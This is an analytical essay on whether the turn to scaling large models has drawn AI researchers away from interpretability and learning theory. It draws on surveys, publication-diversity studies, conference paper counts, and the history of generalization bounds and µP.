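
There is some evidence that academics benefit from working with industry. In *Towards Industrial Convergence*, Houssard (2025) studied a sample of papers with associated code from four areas of AI. Teams with both academic and industrial authors tended to follow industry's practices, and their papers and code were more successful than those of purely academic teams. An ambitious academic could reasonably conclude that an industrial co-author is worth having. But companies may choose to work with people who were already likely to succeed. A collaboration with industry could also just as well be about interpretability as about scaling.

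Score-based rewards probably affect the three kinds of research differently. An efficiency paper can report a number, such as the compute saved at equal performance, so it can compete under the same rules as a scaling paper. A theorem has a proof that reviewers can check, even if nobody can apply it to a real model. An interpretability researcher who claims to have found how a network stores the names of countries has neither such a number nor a proof, and so depends more on reviewers who care about the explanation.

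### What researchers believe about scaling

Two surveys suggest that most researchers do not believe in scaling. In mid-2022, Julian Michael and colleagues surveyed researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI concerned with text and speech, for the NLP Community Metasurvey. They received 480 responses and based their main results on 327 people who had recently published at least twice in the field's leading venues, about 5% of all researchers who had done so.

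Only 17% of survey respondents agreed that existing techniques, scaled up with the compute and data that could become available this century, would practically solve any important real-world problem in language processing. Respondents also guessed how their colleagues would answer, and on average they guessed that 47% would agree. Most respondents, 72%, thought that the field focused too much on scale.

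If researchers choose topics partly by guessing what reviewers and employers will admire, a mistaken view of what their colleagues think can sustain a trend that few of them believe in. A student who doubts that scaling will solve everything may still work on it because everyone else seems convinced. This is a plausible reading of the 30-point gap, but the survey did not ask whether anyone had changed topic for that reason. The statement was also extreme, so someone could reject it and still think that scaling was the best available bet or the best choice for a career.

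The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, asked about a different goal in a survey for its 2025 panel report on the future of AI research. About two-thirds of the 475 respondents worked in academia. Asked how likely scaling up current approaches was to produce artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with the full range of human abilities, 76% answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely". People in the laboratories that train the largest models might well have answered differently, and opinions may have changed as AI has advanced since both surveys.

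Both results are consistent with the idea that researchers follow the returns. Work on scaling can pay well even if scaling doesn't lead to general intelligence, and researchers who doubt that it will can still take those jobs. But the surveys make it harder to explain the rush to scale by a shared belief that it will, which leaves more to be explained by incentives.

### The case for following the crowd

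Convergence can also be good for a science. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), the historian and philosopher Thomas Kuhn argued that a mature science needs a paradigm, a set of shared achievements and standards that researchers mostly take for granted. Before Newton, he wrote, each author of a book on light had to start from the foundations. Once physicists agreed on those foundations, they could build specialized instruments and study narrow questions in great detail. Agreement also made failures easier to notice, because physicists could compare their results with precise expectations.

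Large neural networks offer some of these advantages. Thousands of researchers use similar architectures and software, so they can check each other's results and reuse each other's tools. They can also use scaling laws to make precise forecasts, and when a large training run misses its forecast, theorists have a specific discrepancy to explain. The comparison is weaker in that physicists after Newton shared a theory of why things moved as well as a way of working, whereas researchers today mostly agree on how to scale models.

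The philosopher Philip Kitcher gave a different reason not to worry too much about ambition. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), he considered scientists choosing between two approaches to a problem, one more promising than the other. If they all join the approach most likely to succeed, nobody tries the other, though the community would be better off if some did. But as one approach gets crowded, the other becomes more attractive to scientists who want credit, because they would share it with fewer people if they succeeded, even though success is less likely.

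This is nearly the same rule that leads to overcrowding in Hopenhayn and Squintani's model. If all forty researchers in the example ignored credit and joined the more valuable problem, the expected value of their work would be 3.20. Competition for credit moves two of them to the quiet problem and raises the expected value to 3.33, while the planner's 30–10 split gives 3.50. Scientists competing for credit do better in Kitcher's comparison because he compares them with scientists who all choose the same problem, and worse in Hopenhayn and Squintani's because they compare them with an ideal planner.

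Kitcher's argument fits a common career decision. An academic who cannot hope to train the best model may choose interpretability because fewer people work on it and a good result will stand out. But this works only if the community gives explanations the credit they deserve. If reviewers in the example valued the quiet problem at 0.8 instead of 1, the last two people working on it would leave as well. The complaints about benchmarks matter because even a fairly small bias against explanatory work can remove the incentive Kitcher relies on.

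The economist Michael Mandler is also less confident that credit will solve the problem. In his model (Mandler 2011), scientists who pick the project with the highest expected value can end up making slight variations on existing work and passing over new lines of research that would eventually generate more value, partly by making further projects possible. Rewarding citations may or may not correct this. It helps to have some scientists who are secretive and like taking risks, and Acemoglu similarly found that a field benefits from researchers whose interests lead them away from the most profitable work. On both accounts, a few researchers who persist in studying why networks work, despite the greater rewards for scaling, contribute more to the field than they are rewarded for.

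## What publication records show

If the returns to scale have drawn researchers away from explaining models, their papers should show it. Three studies of very large sets of papers found either that AI research stopped becoming more varied around 2017 or that computer science as a whole has become more uniform. These findings fit Sutskever's complaint that everyone began doing the same thing. They are weaker evidence about understanding, because a field can settle on one kind of model and then put more effort into explaining it. Counts of papers by kind of work address the question more directly, but they are much rougher.

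### Three measures of a narrowing field

Klinger and colleagues downloaded the whole of arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, often before peer review. It held 1.84 million articles by August 2020. They picked out the AI papers, used software to group the words in the abstracts into more than 500 topics, and calculated how varied the topics were each year. One of their measures, balance, is how evenly papers are spread across the topics. Another, the Weitzman measure, adds up the differences between topics, regardless of how many papers each has. The Rao–Stirling measure combines the two and is roughly the average distance between the topics of two random papers.

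Balance and Rao–Stirling diversity both rose strongly after 2012, when deep learning took off, and then levelled off from 2017. The Weitzman measure rose earlier and more smoothly. The results were broadly similar when Klinger and colleagues drew 1,000 papers from each year between 2010 and 2020, so the growth of the field doesn't explain them. In some versions diversity fell slightly at the end, but mostly it stopped rising, and AI research was still more varied in 2020 than in 2012.

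Papers with at least one company author were less varied than other papers on every measure, in repeated samples of 1,000 papers from each group. MIT, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley had some of the narrowest profiles in the data, along with Google and Microsoft, although the estimates for single organizations are very uncertain.

A much larger study found a sharper change. Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, analyzed 7.2 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025. From each abstract they took the ten most distinctive words, meaning words that are frequent in that abstract but rare in others. They then counted how many papers had each keyword in a given year, and calculated how unequal the counts were using the Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes. For $n$ keywords with counts $x_1 \le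 x_2 \le \dots \le x_n$, it is

$$G = \frac{2\sum_{i=1}^{n} i\,x_i}{n\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i} - \frac{n+1}{n}$$

This equals the average difference between the counts of two keywords picked at random, divided by twice the average count. It is 0 if all keywords are equally common and approaches 1 if one keyword among very many accounts for nearly all of the total count. The table shows made-up cases with five keywords.

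| Papers with each keyword | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|
| 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 0 |
| 8, 13, 19, 26, 34 | 0.26 |
| 5, 11, 19, 26, 39 | 0.33 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 96 | 0.76 |

Lu and colleagues found that the coefficient stayed flat from 1990 until 2017 and then rose from 0.26 to 0.33 by 2025. In the made-up example, that rise would take the most common keyword from 34 papers to 39 and the rarest from 8 to 5. The emphasis clearly changed, but researchers were still far from all working on one subject. Citations also became more unequal, with their Gini coefficient rising from 0.60 to a peak of 0.69 before falling slightly.

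Growth in the number of papers may have affected the coefficient, because measures of inequality can drift as a sample gets bigger and picks up more rare words. Lu and colleagues repeated the calculation with five and fifteen keywords per paper but, unlike Klinger and colleagues, did not use an equal number of papers from each year. Still, the coefficient hardly moved between 1990 and 2017, when the field also grew a great deal.

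AI's share of computer science papers rose from 40% to more than 55% between 2017 and 2025. Newcomers alone could account for that rise, but Lu and colleagues also tracked whether existing authors changed fields. They labelled each of 3.7 million authors, year by year, as working on AI, systems (such as networks and databases) or theory, depending on where most of the author's papers fell that year, and counted a switch whenever the label changed. Of 918,862 switches, 53.8% ended in AI.

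Up to half of all switches could have ended in AI even if the field had lost as many people as it gained, so 53.8% is a less lopsided majority than it sounds. No more than the remaining 46.2% can have started in AI, which means that arrivals outnumbered departures by at least 70,000 over 36 years. The gap is larger if many of the other switches were between systems and theory. Researchers therefore moved toward AI on balance, as the argument from rewards predicts, but many may also have left it.

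It is less clear which researchers moved into AI. Lu and colleagues estimate that the chance of moving peaks at an academic age of 31.8, and they define academic age as the number of years since a researcher's first publication. By that definition, the peak comes closer to retirement than to the middle of a career, yet they describe the typical switcher as a moderately established researcher in mid-career.

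Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, compared whole papers instead of keywords. They collected 2.5 million full texts from five disciplines, published between 2015 and 2025, and calculated the average Jensen–Shannon distance between pairs of papers from the same discipline and year. This measure treats a paper as a list of words, each with the proportion of the text that it makes up. If $P_w$ and $Q_w$ are the proportions for word $w$ in two papers, and $M_w$ is the average of the two, the distance is

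$$d = \sqrt{\frac{1}{2}\sum_w P_w \log_2\frac{P_w}{M_w} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_w Q_w \log_2\frac{Q_w}{M_w}}$$

Suppose one tiny paper consists of the words "model" and "theorem" in equal parts, and another of "model" and "benchmark". The shared word adds nothing to the distance. The other two words add 0.25 each, and the distance is the square root of the total, √0.5, or about 0.71. Identical papers have a distance of 0, and papers with no words in common have a distance of 1. Two real papers picked at random overlap so little that their distance is usually close to 1.

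The average distance barely changed in mathematics and physics. In computer science it fell almost linearly from 2015, though slightly more slowly after 2021. Bekkerman and colleagues examined the most common technical terms and concluded that the field was converging on deep learning and, later, generative AI.

Their results for medicine and biology show how this kind of evidence can mislead. Papers there also seemed to be growing more alike, especially after 2022, but much of the similarity came from standard passages on licensing, data sharing and author contributions. When Bekkerman and colleagues removed 105 such phrases, most of the apparent narrowing disappeared.

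They did not apply a similar filter to computer science, where papers have also become more standardized. They found that over the decade, the share of computer science papers with a "Related Work" section rose from 32% to 66%, the share with an "Experiments" section rose from 31% to 59%, and the share that followed a standard seven-section order rose from 1% to 19%. Some of the convergence in computer science could therefore be in format. Format probably doesn't explain all of it, because two other studies with different methods found a change in subject matter, but the change in format makes the size of the fall hard to interpret.

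### Timing, labels and vocabulary

If the race to build larger language models had caused the narrowing, the narrowing should have started or sped up after 2020, when Kaplan and colleagues published their scaling laws. The plateau in Klinger and colleagues' data and the rise in Lu and colleagues' began in about 2017. The fall that Bekkerman and colleagues measured was already under way when their data begin in 2015, and it slowed a little as the race intensified.

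Language models were also a small subject at the time. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) extracted keywords from 80,814 papers at five leading AI conferences between 2017 and 2025. Up to and including 2022, fewer than 340 papers a year had a keyword containing "language model", and in 2022 they made up under 4% of the total. The number reached 944 in 2023 and 3,720, or about 19% of the total, in 2025. The field had been narrowing for at least five years before language models took up much of it.

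This doesn't rule out scaling in the broader sense as a cause. AlexNet already owed much of its success to a large dataset and fast processors, and the transformer made much larger models practical. Lu and colleagues attribute the break in their data to the transformer. The dates fit an account in which deep learning made the field converge, with scaling as part of its appeal, better than one in which a varied field thrived until companies discovered scaling laws.

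The labels in these studies are another reason for care. Lu and colleagues report that theory's share of computer science has shrunk and that theorists have steadily moved to other areas. They use "theory" to mean theoretical computer science, which covers subjects such as cryptography, quantum algorithms, error-correcting codes and the complexity of graph problems. They put explainable AI under AI, along with stochastic gradient optimization, the study of the training method that neural networks use. Their finding therefore doesn't show that scaling has drawn researchers away from learning theory. A specialist in graph algorithms who started proving theorems about how neural networks learn would probably count as having left theory for AI.

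Switches into AI are therefore weak evidence of whether people moved toward scaling or toward understanding. Some of the physicists and mathematicians whom Simon and colleagues welcome into deep learning theory would look much the same in this data as people who joined a company to train chatbots.

A converging vocabulary also does not mean that ideas are disappearing. Lu and colleagues tried to count ideas directly as well. They treated every noun as an idea, counting it as new when it first appeared in at least ten papers in two consecutive years and as dead after three years below that standard. By this measure, the share of new ideas jumped after AlexNet and again after the transformer, and declined after each jump. The stock of living ideas also fell below the growth curve they had fitted to it, which they interpret as exhaustion. But AI gained more new ideas than other parts of computer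 science and lost fewer, which is odd if scaling has done the most damage in AI.

Counting nouns is also a poor way to measure ideas about how models work. Interpretability researchers gave new meanings to old words such as "feature" and "circuit", and a count of nouns would miss the change. It can also miss disagreements. The paper by Cagnetta and colleagues and *Neural Scaling Universality* share many words but disagree about what sets a scaling law's exponents, and that difference matters more for understanding than most differences in vocabulary.

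Lu and colleagues worry mainly about the next breakthrough. They argue that new methods come from recombining ideas, so a field that converges completely on its winning method loses the variety that might produce a successor. They may be right, and something similar could apply to explanations, which often borrow from neighbouring fields. But their evidence covers the variety of subjects in computer science, and they do not separate papers that explain how models work from papers that improve them. Klinger and colleagues also caution that measures based on shares can understate the range of ideas in a growing community, and that caution applies here too.

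### Safety and interpretability papers at three conferences

A more direct approach is to sort papers by topic. One such exercise used a language model to classify papers by their titles and abstracts. It covered every paper accepted since 2019 at three leading machine learning conferences, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and NeurIPS (formerly NIPS). The model classified 2,328 of the 55,794 papers as AI safety.

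| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (ICLR and ICML only) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

Interpretability was the largest subfield, with 657 papers over the whole period. Training models to follow human intentions had 457, and making models robust to deliberately misleading inputs had 298. Between 2023 and 2025, the number of accepted papers almost doubled, while the number of safety papers grew more than sevenfold. The fastest growth came in the years when language models took over much of the field. If these papers are a fair sample of work on understanding, both the absolute and relative versions of the crowding-out claim are false at these conferences.

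Safety papers may not be a fair sample of research into why models work, because safety and understanding overlap but are different things. A paper on training a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests counts as safety even if nobody learns why the training works. Interpretability makes up 28% of the safety papers and only 1.2% of all the papers, and the published totals don't break it down by year. It overtook robustness as the largest safety topic in 2023, so it has grown, but the growth of safety as a whole may overstate the growth of interpretability.

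The low starting point is also suspicious, because the definition of safety centred on advanced models and the risk that they pursue the wrong goals, which few people wrote about in 2019. Earlier work on explaining image classifiers would probably have fallen into a separate class that covered explainable AI, truthfulness and reliability.

Author keywords suggest that the language model's count missed quite a lot of interpretability work. *The AI Conference Peer Review Crisis Demands Author Feedback and Reviewer Rewards* (2025) lists the keywords that entered or left the top twenty at ICLR each year, and "interpretability" entered in 2020. The language model found only 26 safety papers at all three conferences combined that year, which seems too low if interpretability was one of the most popular subjects at one of them. The keywords cover all submissions, including rejected ones, which explains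 some of the difference, but interpretability clearly did not start from almost nothing.

In the same keyword list, "large language model" and "diffusion model" entered the top twenty in 2023, while "interpretability" and "computer vision" dropped out and then returned in 2024. A keyword can lose its place in a ranking because others have grown faster, and nobody supposes that vision research collapsed for a year. The changes show that language models became fashionable very quickly, but are weak evidence that they crowded out interpretability research.

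Even if the growth is real, scaling need not have caused it. Money for safety research grew over the same period, and a funder worried about future AI might have paid for interpretability even if models had improved slowly. A search of the safety papers' affiliations and acknowledgments found links to known safety organizations or funders in about 600 of the roughly 2,300 papers whose full text was available. In 2026 the figure was 150 out of 954. The search missed some links, but most of the recent growth seems to have come from researchers outside the dedicated safety organizations. This could be because models had become more interesting or more worrying to ordinary machine learning researchers, or because researchers had started to describe their existing work as safety when the word became popular. A classifier that reads only abstracts would have trouble telling the difference.

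### Theory, interpretability and efficiency in 2026

None of this covers learning theory or efficiency, for which the most detailed figures come from a single conference. PIRA's blog post *What ICLR 2026 Is Really About* sorted 5,410 posters from the conference into overlapping categories. That total is close to the official count of 5,357 accepted papers in ICLR (2026). Of the posters, 2,260 (41.8%) had language models or other general-purpose models as a theme, and 1,037 (19.2%) had a "theory-like signal".

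Of the 2,260 posters on language models, 47.0% dealt with efficiency, including ways to compress models or run them with less compute. Another 18.4% dealt with mechanistic interpretability or the analysis of models' internal representations. There were 2.6 efficiency posters for each interpretability poster, though one poster can count as both. PIRA also notes that theory at the conference was often tied to practical subjects, such as why transformers perform well on new data.

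These numbers are sizable for fields that scaling has supposedly crowded out, but PIRA does not explain how the papers were sorted, and one year of data cannot show a trend. Papers can also easily qualify for a category like this one. For example, a paper that proposes a faster training method and proves a short theorem about it might well have a theory-like signal, although theory isn't its main subject.

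ICLR asks authors to choose one primary area when they submit a paper. *ICLR 2026 Submission Storm*, by the forum user root, lists the ten largest areas among 19,658 submissions to the conference.

| Kind of work | Posters touching on it (PIRA) | Submissions with it as primary area (root) |
|---|---|---|
| Language and other general-purpose models | 41.8% | 20.2% |
| Safety and alignment | 17.6% | 7.7%, including fairness |
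| Interpretability | 7.7%, in language models only | 3.5%, as "explainable AI" |
| Theory | 19.2% | Not among the ten largest areas |
| Efficiency | 19.6%, in language models only | Not among the ten largest areas |

The tenth-largest primary area had 2.35% of submissions, so learning theory had at most that share. Theory therefore made up about a fifth of the conference or less than a fortieth, depending on how it is counted. Part of the gap could come from comparing posters with submissions, if theory papers were more likely to be accepted. Most of it surely comes from the difference between papers that contain some theory and papers that are about theory. Optimization, the study of how training methods find good parameters, had another 4.5% of submissions, and some of that work is theoretical too.

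Another reason efficiency is missing from the right-hand column is that the areas describe the type of system a paper studies as often as its research question. A researcher who finds a more efficient way to run a language model can choose "foundation models" as the primary area, and there may be no better option.

No count has a category for scaling itself. Few authors at an academic conference can train a very large model, and Klinger and colleagues point out that companies may not disclose all their research. Conference papers therefore include much of the work on understanding but only part of the scaling work that may have crowded it out. If theorists leave university laboratories to train models in secret, the number of theory papers may fall, but theory's share of all papers will hardly change if researchers in other subjects leave at a similar rate.

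### What a better series would need

The share of papers in each official primary area over several years would be better evidence, and much of the data exists. Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, hosts a collection of accepted ICML papers with one dataset per year. The 2026 dataset assigns each paper to one of 84 official areas. *Learning representations of learning representations* (2024) provides the abstracts of all ICLR submissions from 2017 to 2024, including the rejected ones, with labels based on keywords. Rejected papers would be especially useful because they could show whether reviewers have become less willing to accept explanatory work or researchers less willing to write it.

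Adding up the official areas would not be enough, however, because they group research on why models work with other research. "Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why" is listed under "large language models" at ICML 2026, and so is a method for compressing the inputs of models that handle images and sound. The first paper tries to explain how models store facts, while the second reduces the computation needed to run them. NeurIPS lists interpretability under the social and economic aspects of machine learning, next to privacy and fairness. Its theory area combines learning theory with control theory and algorithmic game theory, which are mostly not about why models work.

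Jurgens (2026), in *The Future of NLP May Not Be at NLP Conferences*, followed 4,181 established researchers in natural language processing. The share of their papers published at general machine learning conferences, such as ICLR and NeurIPS, rose from about 4% in 2015 to 31% in 2025. Jurgens found that this had more to do with changing habits about where to publish than with changing topics. He also estimated that a paper at one of these conferences gets 75% to 118% more citations than it would have got at a language conference, which gives researchers a good reason to move.

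Language papers that once went elsewhere now appear at ICLR and NeurIPS, which lowers theory's share there even if no theorist leaves and the newcomers do the same work as before. A falling share would therefore be weak evidence of crowding out unless it also appeared with those papers excluded. A better test would be to have experts read a few hundred randomly chosen papers from each year and sort them by whether they explain a model, improve one or make one cheaper. The experts would sometimes disagree, but they could report how often, and the categories would at least match the question.

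### Computational linguistics

In *On Tables with Numbers, with Numbers*, Kogkalidis and Chatzikyriakidis (2024) see "a waning reliance on theory" in computational linguistics, the study of language with computers, and say that researchers now substitute larger models for it. They counted by hand the experimental results in the tables of the 50 most cited papers from each year between 2014 and 2023. The number rose markedly over that period. Most recent papers in the sample have between 100 and 300 results, and some have up to 1,000.

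They argue that these numbers are less and less informative. If a paper has to beat earlier results to get published, every published paper will have beaten them, so readers learn nothing from that fact. Researchers learn which model scores higher but not what that implies about language. The largest models are also too expensive for most people to retrain, so few people can check the numbers.

The count shows that tables have grown, but longer tables need not mean less theory. Ablation studies also fill tables with numbers, and they are the sort of experiment that Rahimi and Recht wanted more of. Showing that theory has declined would require counting how many papers used or tested a theory in 2014 and in 2023.

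Khanbayov and Kurban's figures for ACL, the field's main conference, give some idea of what research language models displaced. Papers with "large language models" as a topic went from 5 in 2022 to 447 in 2025. Papers on neural machine translation peaked at 64 in 2019 and have been flat since 2022, even though the conference has almost tripled in size. Translation with neural networks was an engineering problem with its own benchmarks, so its shrinking share shows one kind of model-building replacing another.

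Kogkalidis and Chatzikyriakidis also acknowledge that the linguistic theories their field gave up had fallen short of expectations, and that there is still no sign of agreement on what a working mechanical account of language would look like. One possible explanation is that researchers turned to models because the theories had failed. Another, mentioned in a footnote, is that machine learning researchers finished with vision, moved on to language and set aside the linguists' expertise to make room for their own methods. Only the second would be crowding out, and Kogkalidis and Chatzikyriakidis don't try to decide between them.

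In either case, computational linguistics mainly lost theory about language. A theory of grammar could have thrived in 2014 without explaining why neural networks work. The paper mentions that researchers now look for a theory inside the model, and presents this as a sign of how little the older theories had to offer. These researchers study how trained networks represent language, a subject that barely existed when networks handled language poorly.

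## Learning theory: displaced by scaling or stalled by its own results

Computational linguists may have turned to large models because their own theories had disappointed them, and learning theory may also have faltered because of its own results. In the mid-2010s, its leading research programme tried to prove that a trained network would do nearly as well on new data as on its training data. Experiments in 2016 and 2019 badly damaged that programme, and OpenAI did not publish its scaling laws until 2020. If theorists lost standing because of those experiments, the race to scale language models explains little of that loss. Paper counts don't help much to settle the question, because theory's share of papers depends heavily on what counts as theory.

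### How a generalization bound works

A generalization bound is a guarantee about the gap between a model's error on its training examples and its error on new ones. The reasoning starts from a class of candidate models. Any candidate could match the training examples by luck, which is less likely with more examples but more likely with more candidates to choose from. For a class $H$ with $|H|$ candidates and $n$ randomly drawn examples, the simplest bound is

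$$\text{test error} \le \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln|H| + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The bound holds for every candidate at once, with probability at least $1-\delta$. With a million candidates, 50,000 training examples and $\delta$ = 1%, the last term is 0.014. So with at least 99% probability, a model that gets 3% of its training examples wrong will get at most 4.4% of new ones wrong.

For neural networks, this bound is too loose to be informative. A small image classifier with 1.65 million parameters, each stored in 32 bits, has about 53 million bits in total, so $\ln|H|$ is about 37 million. The last term is then about 19, which puts the upper limit on the error rate for new images at about 1,900%, although no error rate can exceed 100%.

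Theorists knew that counting candidates was crude, because many of them make nearly the same predictions. A finer measure is Rademacher complexity, which is how well the class can fit pure noise:

$$\hat{R}_n(H) = \mathbb{E}_{\sigma}\left[\max_{h \in H} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \sigma_i\, h(x_i)\right]$$

Each $\sigma_i$ is a label of +1 or −1 chosen by coin toss, and $h(x_i)$ is the candidate's answer for example $i$. The formula takes the candidate that agrees best with the random labels and averages its score over many sets of tosses. A class with a single fixed candidate scores 0, and a class that can fit any labels scores 1. In problems with two possible answers, this score replaces the candidate count in the bound, so a score near 1 makes the guarantee worthless. Theorists hoped that the networks engineers train in practice would form a simple class by some measure like this.

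### Networks that fit random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues tested this hope directly in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). They replaced the labels in two standard image collections with random ones, then trained the usual networks with the usual settings. One photograph of a dog might now be labeled "truck" and the next "ship". Because the labels had no relation to the images, a network could do well on the training images only by memorizing them.

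| Images and labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, true labels | 100% | 85.75% |
| CIFAR10, random labels | 100% | 9.78% |
| ImageNet, true labels | 99.53% | 59.80% |
| ImageNet, random labels | 95.20% | 0.11% |

CIFAR10 has 50,000 training images in 10 classes, and ImageNet has about 1.28 million in 1,000 classes. Test accuracy on random labels was no better than guessing. Memorizing the random labels took only slightly longer than learning the true ones. These runs used no regularization, the term for techniques that discourage memorization. One example is weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step. Regularization improved results on the true labels, but the ImageNet network still fitted 91% of the random labels with two of these techniques in use.

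On CIFAR10, the gap between training and test accuracy was 14 percentage points with true labels and 90 with random ones. The network, images and training procedure were the same in both cases, so a bound that depends only on them must give the same number for both. That number must be at least 90 points to be correct for random labels, so the bound can't explain the much smaller gap with true labels. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) argues that if the networks had effectively formed a simple class, they should have been unable to fit the random labels, and their training error should have been high.

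The result also undercut bounds based on uniform stability, the most that a trained model can change when one training example is replaced. This measure also ignores the labels. Benjamin Recht, who later helped write the "alchemy" speech, co-wrote both the random-label paper and a well-known stability analysis that it undercut.

The experiment did not rule out a bound that depends on the labels or the trained network. Zhang and colleagues examined one possible explanation in linear models, where gradient descent tends to find the exact fit with the smallest weights. But smaller weights did not reliably mean lower test error. On handwritten digits, one way of preprocessing the images increased the overall size of the weights from 220 to 390 while cutting the test error from 1.2% to 0.6%.

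### Bounds that rose as errors fell

Theorists then produced bounds that depended on the trained network, for instance on the size of its weights and how decisively it classified its training examples. In 2019 Nagarajan and Kolter checked such bounds against real networks in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*. According to *the other paper that killed deep learning theory*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, the test error of five-layer networks fell as they trained on more handwritten digits, but the bounds on that error rose.

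Nagarajan and Kolter also built an example in which any bound of this general type must fail. Each input has a signal, which reveals the right answer, and a long string of random noise. A simple classifier learns the signal but also picks up traces of the noise in every training example. New examples have new noise that is almost unrelated to those traces, so the classifier does well on them. Reversing the sign of the noise in every training example produces a set that was just as likely to come up as the original, but the classifier gets every example in it wrong because the traces now favor the wrong answer. A bound that covers every candidate on nearly every possible training set has to allow for this case, so it must allow a gap of nearly 100%.

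This history doesn't fit the crowding-out explanation well. Learning theory was a rival programme, but its main problems came from its own results and began before the scaling laws. There is also little sign that it was close to success. According to the LessWrong post, the field still lacks a result that avoids these problems nearly a decade later. Large networks did contribute to the crisis, because bounds that were reasonable for simpler models became useless for them, but there scaling refuted a theory rather than drawing researchers away from it.

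### The forum debate of 2026

The post's author had argued a day earlier that the random-label paper arguably marked the end of deep learning theory, meaning the attempt to extend classical bounds to neural networks. That target is much narrower than the provocative titles suggest. *The Shallow Reality of 'Deep Learning Theory'*, another series of posts, criticizes classical theory more broadly for having the wrong assumptions, limits, measures and aims.

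Within days the author partly changed their mind. *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)* explains that they had credited the field's best practical result, a method called µP, to the genius of one mathematician, Greg Yang. On rereading the literature, they found that his work grew out of earlier studies of signals in very wide networks. They now accept that at least one tradition in the field has made cumulative progress and correct predictions. They still call the results of 2016 and 2019 "genuinely damning" for the older approaches, and they don't think the newer work solves the puzzles those results raised.

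Readers disagreed about what should come next. Some favoured singular learning theory, which studies how many parameter settings produce much the same behaviour. Others objected that it describes an idealized statistical learner, whereas engineers use gradient descent. They argued almost entirely about whether theories had worked and hardly mentioned competition from scaling. This suggests that learning theory stalled because of its own results, though a few forum posts can't show why theorists in general changed subjects.

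### Learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues set off this debate with a paper proposing a successor to learning theory called learning mechanics. Its practitioners would try to predict what usually happens during training instead of seeking worst-case guarantees. Simon and colleagues offer five kinds of evidence that such a theory is emerging.

Mathematicians can solve some simplified networks exactly. Take a network that multiplies its input by $a$ and then by $b$, when the right overall multiplier is $s$. If $a$ and $b$ start out equal and the steps are tiny, the product $u = ab$ follows

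$$\frac{du}{dt} = 2u(s-u)$$

If $u$ starts at 0.001, the network is halfway to the right answer after 1.9 units of time when $s$ = 2, and after 3.5 when $s$ = 1. The training of a larger linear network breaks down into many equations like this one, so the network learns the strongest patterns in the data first. Realistic networks often behave similarly, learning simple functions before complicated ones.

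Other results describe the limit in which each layer has infinitely many neurons. If the output is the sum of the neurons' contributions divided by the square root of the width, each neuron barely changes in training, which makes the network easy to analyze. But then, unlike real networks, it never develops new internal features. Dividing by the width instead makes each neuron change more, and the network does develop features. µP builds on this second version of the limit.

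The third kind of evidence is empirical laws, of which scaling laws are the best known. Simon and colleagues consider predicting the exponents before training a decisive test of any theory of scaling laws, and no theory yet passes it across realistic settings. Theorists have made more progress on a law about the curvature of the loss. In a bowl-shaped valley with curvature $\lambda$, each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance from the bottom by $1-\eta\lambda$, where $\eta$ is the step size. If $\lambda$ exceeds $2/\eta$, every step overshoots by more than the last. When each step uses all the training data, the curvature typically climbs to about $2/\eta$ and then hovers there. Theorists can largely explain why it stops climbing, but not why it climbs in realistic networks.

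The remaining evidence is that theorists have begun to work out, separately from the rest of training, the settings that engineers choose, and that very different systems share some behaviour. For example, image generators with different architectures produce nearly identical pictures when they start from the same random noise. Some of this shared behaviour became visible only as models grew.

*Quick Paper Review*, by the same forum author, objects that most of this research explains facts people already knew, with µP the notable exception, and that the programme does not try to work out what algorithm a particular network has learned. Both objections seem fair. Predicting how fast a network learns is useful, but a company would need something else to find out why its model gave a dangerous answer.

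### µP, a theory that serves scaling

Engineers have to choose a network's hyperparameters, such as the learning rate (the step size $\eta$) and the size of the initial random weights. Bad choices can ruin a training run, and nobody can afford to train an enormous model dozens of times to find good ones. They would like to tune a small model and copy its settings to the large one, but the best settings normally change with the network's width.

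*Tensor Programs V* (2022), by Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues, illustrates the reason with a tiny network. It multiplies a number $x$ by a list of $n$ weights $U$, and then combines the results using another $n$ weights $V$, so that $f(x) = V^\top U x$. In the standard setup the weights in $U$ have variance 1 and those in $V$ have variance $1/n$. After one step with a learning rate of 1, $V$ becomes $V + \theta U$ and $U$ becomes $U + \theta V$, where $\theta$ depends on the error. The output therefore changes by

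$$\theta x\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} U_i^2 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} V_i^2\right)$$

plus a term in $\theta^2$ that does not grow with the width. The first sum has $n$ squares that average 1, so it is about $n$. One step therefore changes the output by roughly $256\,\theta x$ in a network of width 256 and $8{,}192\,\theta x$ in one of width 8,192. A learning rate that suits the narrow network makes the wide one explode. Lowering the rate for the whole network is a poor remedy, because other parts of a real model then hardly learn.

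µP, short for Maximal Update Parametrization, gives each layer its own scaling. Here it reduces the variance of $V$ to $1/n^2$, divides the learning rate for $V$ by $n$ and multiplies the one for $U$ by $n$. This divides the first sum by $n$ and multiplies the second by $n$, so each comes to about 1 at any width. The same basic learning rate now suits both networks.

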